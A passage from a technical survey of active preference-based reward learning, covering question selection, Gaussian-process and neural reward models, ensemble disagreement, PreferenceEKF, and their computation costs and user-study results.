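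Twelve people each tried four versions of the program, with the belief edited or unedited and with or without an explanation. After ten questions, editing the belief and adding explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and some wanted to balance all the features themselves. The researchers gave the program the correct groups of features and used simulated demonstrations, so they did not test what happens when the features are grouped incorrectly.

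The same researchers checked whether answering questions is less work than giving more demonstrations. They compared their participants with 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot by physically moving its arm. Answering questions was less physically demanding (a score of 3.8 versus 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

This method picks trajectories from a bank of 50,000 prepared in advance instead of synthesising them. Such a bank often has too few of the trajectories needed for useful questions. In the kitchen experiment with a real arm, few trajectories stayed clear of both the stove and the cat, so the program had few questions from which it could learn to balance the two.

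### Where the computing goes now

Of these methods, only DemPref has a reported time for synthesising a question, 45 seconds on the Fetch arm. Its demonstration reduces the number of questions but not the size of the search for each one. Feature questions and targeted queries avoid the search by using trajectories prepared beforehand. Info-Synth's search takes very little computation because it chooses three gains instead of a sequence of actions.

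In CRED, the cost has moved into planning. Suppose the program plans for ten weight vectors in each of 20 environments, or 200 plans per question. To match the 36 seconds that Biyik and colleagues measured for a driving question in 2024, each plan would have to take less than 0.18 seconds. The ten plans for one environment can run at the same time, which would allow 1.8 seconds each. But Bayesian optimisation normally picks an environment only after seeing the results from the previous ones, so the 20 rounds have to follow one another. (The researchers suggest evaluating several environments at once.)

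Whether it is practical to plan for candidate rewards during a session depends on the planner's speed. Finding the best route through a network of nine junctions is trivial. For Lunar Lander, CRED trains a new agent by reinforcement learning for each sampled reward, which is likely to take far longer than a person will wait. A robot needs a planner anyway to act on the reward it has learned. If that planner is fast, planning for candidate rewards adds little delay and gives people sensible motions to compare. If it is slow, it is better to plan for a fixed set of plausible rewards before the session, as Basu and colleagues did, although some of those plans will become irrelevant as the answers come in.

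## Keeping track of uncertainty in more flexible reward models

Most of the methods so far score a trajectory with a weighted sum of a few hand-designed features. With four features, the belief covers only four weights, so 1,000 samples describe it reasonably well, and scoring a trajectory under each sample takes four multiplications. Weighted sums are still common in robotics, and *Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, uses one too.

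But a weighted sum can only reward more of a feature or less of it, not a moderate amount. Engineers get around this by building the ideal amount into the feature. In the driving simulation that Katz and colleagues used, the speed feature is −(v − 1)², which is highest when the speed v is 1. A person's answers can change the weight on this feature, but they can't move the ideal speed to, say, 0.8.

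With a more flexible reward model, the program could learn the ideal speed from people's answers. But the model has more unknowns, so the program needs another way to represent its belief about them.

### A belief about a whole function

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) keeps the hand-made features but replaces the weighted sum with an unknown function f, so that R(ξ) = f(φ(ξ)). The belief about f is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the rewards of any list of trajectories as jointly Gaussian, and a formula called the kernel determines how strongly two of those rewards are related:

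k(φ_i, φ_j) = exp(−θ|φ_i − φ_j|²)

With θ = 1, the rewards of two trajectories whose features are 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.78, so learning about one reveals a lot about the other. At a distance of 2, the correlation is only 0.02. The full kernel subtracts a second term that sets the reward at one reference point to zero, because adding a constant to every reward does not change any comparison.

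If a person prefers a golf shot at 20 degrees to one at 0 degrees and to one at 40 degrees, a reward proportional to the angle cannot fit both answers. The Gaussian process can raise its reward estimate around 20 degrees and lower it on either side, while its estimates for angles far from all three remain uncertain.

To update the belief, the program needs a model of how people answer. The 2020 method uses the probit formula, which is close in shape to the logistic one:

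P(A) = Φ((R_A − R_B) / (√2 σ))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x, and σ sets how noisy the answers are. Multiplying a Gaussian belief by this formula does not give another Gaussian, so the program approximates the result. It finds the most probable rewards for all the trajectories it has asked about, then fits a Gaussian centered on them whose width matches the curvature of the true belief at that point. This method, called the Laplace approximation, replaces the Metropolis sampler.

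The program chooses questions by information gain, which it can estimate from the mean and variance of the reward gap without drawing samples. Suppose σ is 1 and two questions both have an expected gap of zero. If the variance of the gap is 0.1, the program is fairly sure that the trajectories are nearly tied, and the answer yields about 0.02 bits. If the variance is 2, one trajectory is probably better but the program does not know which, and the answer yields about 0.28 bits. (The published approximation doubles the variance in one term and would give 0.04 and 0.41 bits, but it ranks the two questions in the same order.)

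### The cost of each answer

Unlike a belief about a fixed set of weights, the Gaussian process must track two more trajectories after every answer, so N answers require a 2N by 2N matrix. The matrix is 30 by 30 after 15 answers and 400 by 400 after 200. Inverting a matrix the standard way takes time proportional to the cube of its size, so the larger one requires about 2,400 times as much arithmetic.

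Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, timed the method over sessions of 200 questions. The program picked each question from pairs of 1,000 prepared trajectories, so it did not have to search for trajectories. It still took an average of 82 to 84 seconds per question on all three simulated tasks, about as long as the 2018 search took for a driving question. They considered experiments with more than 200 questions too computationally demanding.

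Part of this wait is probably avoidable. A computer can invert a 400-by-400 matrix in a fraction of a second, so scoring the 499,500 pairs must take most of the time. A program could calculate the covariances between all 1,000 trajectories once after each answer and then score every pair by looking up a few numbers.

Bıyık and colleagues reduced the computation differently, by requiring one trajectory in each question to be the best according to the current estimate. This left only about 1,000 pairs to score, which took 0.12 seconds. The restricted version learns less about the reward as a whole, but it suits tasks where the robot only needs to find the best trajectory. In simulated driving, it found good trajectories sooner than the full method, but the full method later overtook it. With the simulated swimming robot, it stayed ahead for all 200 questions.

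A more flexible model also requires more data as the number of features grows. The simulated swimmer had ten features, its average states and actions. When the true reward was a weighted sum of the features, the Gaussian process still predicted answers less accurately than the linear model after 200 questions, though it was improving. On the driving and tossing tasks, with four and two features respectively, it eventually matched the linear model. When the true reward was quadratic, it did better than the linear model on all three tasks.

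### Teaching a robot mini-golf

The 2020 study tested the method with ten people and a real Fetch arm. Each person gave the eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, without telling the robot the scores or where the targets were. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the two features. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest near a corner of the area the robot can reach, so it cannot favour a target in the middle.

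Everyone answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random test questions, all in mixed order. They then watched the best shot according to each learned reward and rated each shot from 1 to 9.

| Reward model | Choice of questions | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
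| Weighted sum | Information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than the other two on both measures. The task was designed to expose the weakness of a weighted sum, so the result does not show how often people's real preferences have this shape. A linear model could have represented the scores with an extra feature for the distance to each target, but the engineer would have had to know where the targets were to add it.

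The measured advantage of chosen questions over random ones also depends on the trajectories used in the test. In the simulations, most random trajectories were dull, with the car barely moving or the tossing robot missing the object. The researchers therefore selected varied trajectories for the test. They warn that with too many dull ones, random questions can appear as good as chosen questions, or better.

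### Learning a feature the engineer missed

A Gaussian process cannot make up for a missing feature, so Katz and colleagues used a neural network to learn an extra feature from each driver's answers. The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, its heading and speed, and its distance from the other car. For one driver, the learned feature was highest just to the left of the other car and lower very close to that car and off the road. It could not distinguish being ahead of the other car from being behind it, because the network received only the distance between them. Adding an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking revealed that this driver preferred to be in front.

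The program learned the feature only after the driver had answered all 100 training questions. It had chosen those questions using a belief about the weights of the four hand-made features, so it could not look for situations that would reveal what those features missed. It also had no measure of its uncertainty about the new feature. Katz and colleagues suggest alternating between learning features and asking questions.

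### Disagreement among several networks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the entire reward formula with a neural network. The network computes a reward for each time step from what the robot observes and does. The program adds up these rewards over each clip, which lasts one or two seconds, and applies the logistic formula to the totals to predict which of two clips a person will prefer. It also assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

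Three processes run at the same time:

1. A reinforcement learning program practises the task, trying to maximise the reward that the network currently predicts.
2. Another program picks pairs of clips from this practice and sends them to a person.
3. The network trains on the answers collected so far.

A network of this kind can have thousands of parameters, too many for the Metropolis sampler to explore easily. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. The program collects ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and asks about those for which the networks' predictions have the highest variance. If the networks put the chance that a person picks A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.11. If all three predict 0.5, the variance is zero, so the pair gets a low score, as it does under information gain.

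Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, and the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. They used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari video games, with mixed results. One or more of the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

These numbers are much larger than the 70 or so driving questions in Bıyık and Sadigh's study, but each question took far less time. People answered in three to five seconds, so 700 answers took 35 to 58 minutes. At the 2018 speed, computing 70 driving questions one at a time took 92 minutes, not counting the time to answer them. Practice and training continued while people answered, so people rarely had to wait, though the server sometimes ran out of clips for about a minute.

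To achieve this, Christiano and colleagues gave up synthesising questions. The program can only show people clips of motions that the robot has already tried, and the two clips usually begin in different situations, which can make them harder to compare. They also gave up a probability distribution over rewards, and the three networks they used instead give only a rough estimate of the uncertainty. In return, the engineer does not need to write features. For the Atari games, the networks learned directly from the screen images.

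It is unclear how much choosing questions by disagreement helps. Christiano and colleagues call their rule "a crude approximation" and found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks. But *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses disagreement throughout, on the grounds that it reliably produced the best policies of the selection rules tested in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning. *LEMUR* (2026) tests a different rule, which picks the pairs whose answers are most uncertain, and reports only a modest gain over random selection. In those tests, the amount of behaviour shown in each question mattered more than which clips the program chose.

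### A Gaussian belief about part of a network

Zhou and Biyik (2026) developed PreferenceEKF to maintain something closer to a proper belief about a neural reward. A network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters, so a Gaussian belief about all of them would need a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of parameters.

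One way to shrink the problem is to track uncertainty only in the network's last layer, which *Reviving The Classics* (2025) reports works well for language models. Zhou and Biyik instead let all the parameters vary, but only in certain combinations:

θ = θ₀ + Dz

Here θ contains all the network's parameters, θ₀ is a fixed starting point, and D is a fixed matrix. The belief covers only z, a list of 200 numbers, so the belief's covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. Changing one entry of z can change every parameter in the network, but the sizes of those changes relative to one another are always the same.

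To choose D, the program first trains the network on eight answered questions and saves 200 snapshots of the parameters during training. It then finds the main directions in which the parameters moved. Random directions also work well if there are enough of them, so the program can start without any answers.

The program updates the belief with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. In PreferenceEKF, the unknown quantity is z and each answer is a measurement. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the belief, p the predicted probability of A at μ, and H the row of slopes showing how p changes with each entry of z. If y is 1 when the person picks A and 0 when they pick B, the update is

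K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + v)

μ ← μ + K(y − p)

Σ ← Σ − KHΣ

The constant v allows for mistakes. Suppose z is a single number, its variance and v are both 0.07, H is 1 and p is 0.5. Then K is 0.5, and an answer of A raises the mean by 0.25 and halves the variance. If the program had already been confident that the answer would be A, the same answer would have changed very little. The real program also adds a little variance before each answer, and recalculates the slopes several times because p does not change linearly.

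PreferenceEKF can discard each answer after using it for an update, whereas the Metropolis sampler, the Gaussian process and an ensemble all need the past answers again. Each update takes the same amount of work, however many answers came before it. After an update, the program draws 100 values of z, turns each into a complete network, and uses the networks to calculate the information gain of every question in a pool.

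### Accuracy and running time

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection that includes recorded motions of simulated walking robots, a robot hand and a ball moving through mazes. The program chose 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of short clips. Simulated people answered them, making mistakes 5 to 15 per cent of the time. On average over the session, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers significantly better than an ensemble of five networks. It was also more accurate than dropout, which trains one network and switches off random parts of it to get varied predictions. PreferenceEKF was about as accurate as running a sampler on the network's last layer.

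PreferenceEKF took an average of 12 minutes per run, about a fifth of the ensemble's time. Dropout was also slower than PreferenceEKF, and the last-layer sampler took 13 hours. When the program picked its questions at random, PreferenceEKF took ten minutes. If each figure covers one session of 60 questions, the two-minute difference means that scoring the pool took about two seconds per question.

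The comparison favoured PreferenceEKF because the other methods trained repeatedly on all the answers, while PreferenceEKF processed only the newest. But when Zhou and Biyik limited every method to the same amount of computation per update, the ensemble and dropout failed to learn.

They also varied the number of networks used for predictions. The table converts their results into the typical probability that each method assigned to the correct answer, where guessing would score 0.50.

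| Number of networks | PreferenceEKF | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

A large ensemble comes fairly close to PreferenceEKF but requires training every network in it. Each of these figures comes from only three runs.

V-D4RL is a version of the benchmark in which the program receives images instead of positions and speeds. Raw images would make the filter's update too slow, so Zhou and Biyik first used a network trained on photographs to reduce each image to 512 numbers. They adjusted this network using 150 answered questions and then applied PreferenceEKF only to the part that predicts rewards. On three tasks, PreferenceEKF was about as accurate as the ensemble, while dropout did worse. They reported running times only for D4RL.

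Tracking uncertainty better did not make choosing questions much more valuable. On D4RL, PreferenceEKF learned only slightly faster with chosen questions than with random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The ensemble gained far more from choosing its questions but was still less accurate overall, so most of PreferenceEKF's advantage seems to come from how it learns from answers. When Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train robots, however, the rewards from all the methods led to similar behaviour.

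With answers from real people, none of the methods predicted well, and choosing questions did not help. The answers came from many people, who may have wanted different things, and a Gaussian belief has only one peak. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well PreferenceEKF would learn one person's preferences.

PreferenceEKF greatly reduces the computation needed to update the belief, but it avoids searching for trajectories by using recorded clips. A program that synthesised questions for a neural reward would still have to simulate every pair it tried, and the more complicated reward could give the search more local maxima where it can get stuck.
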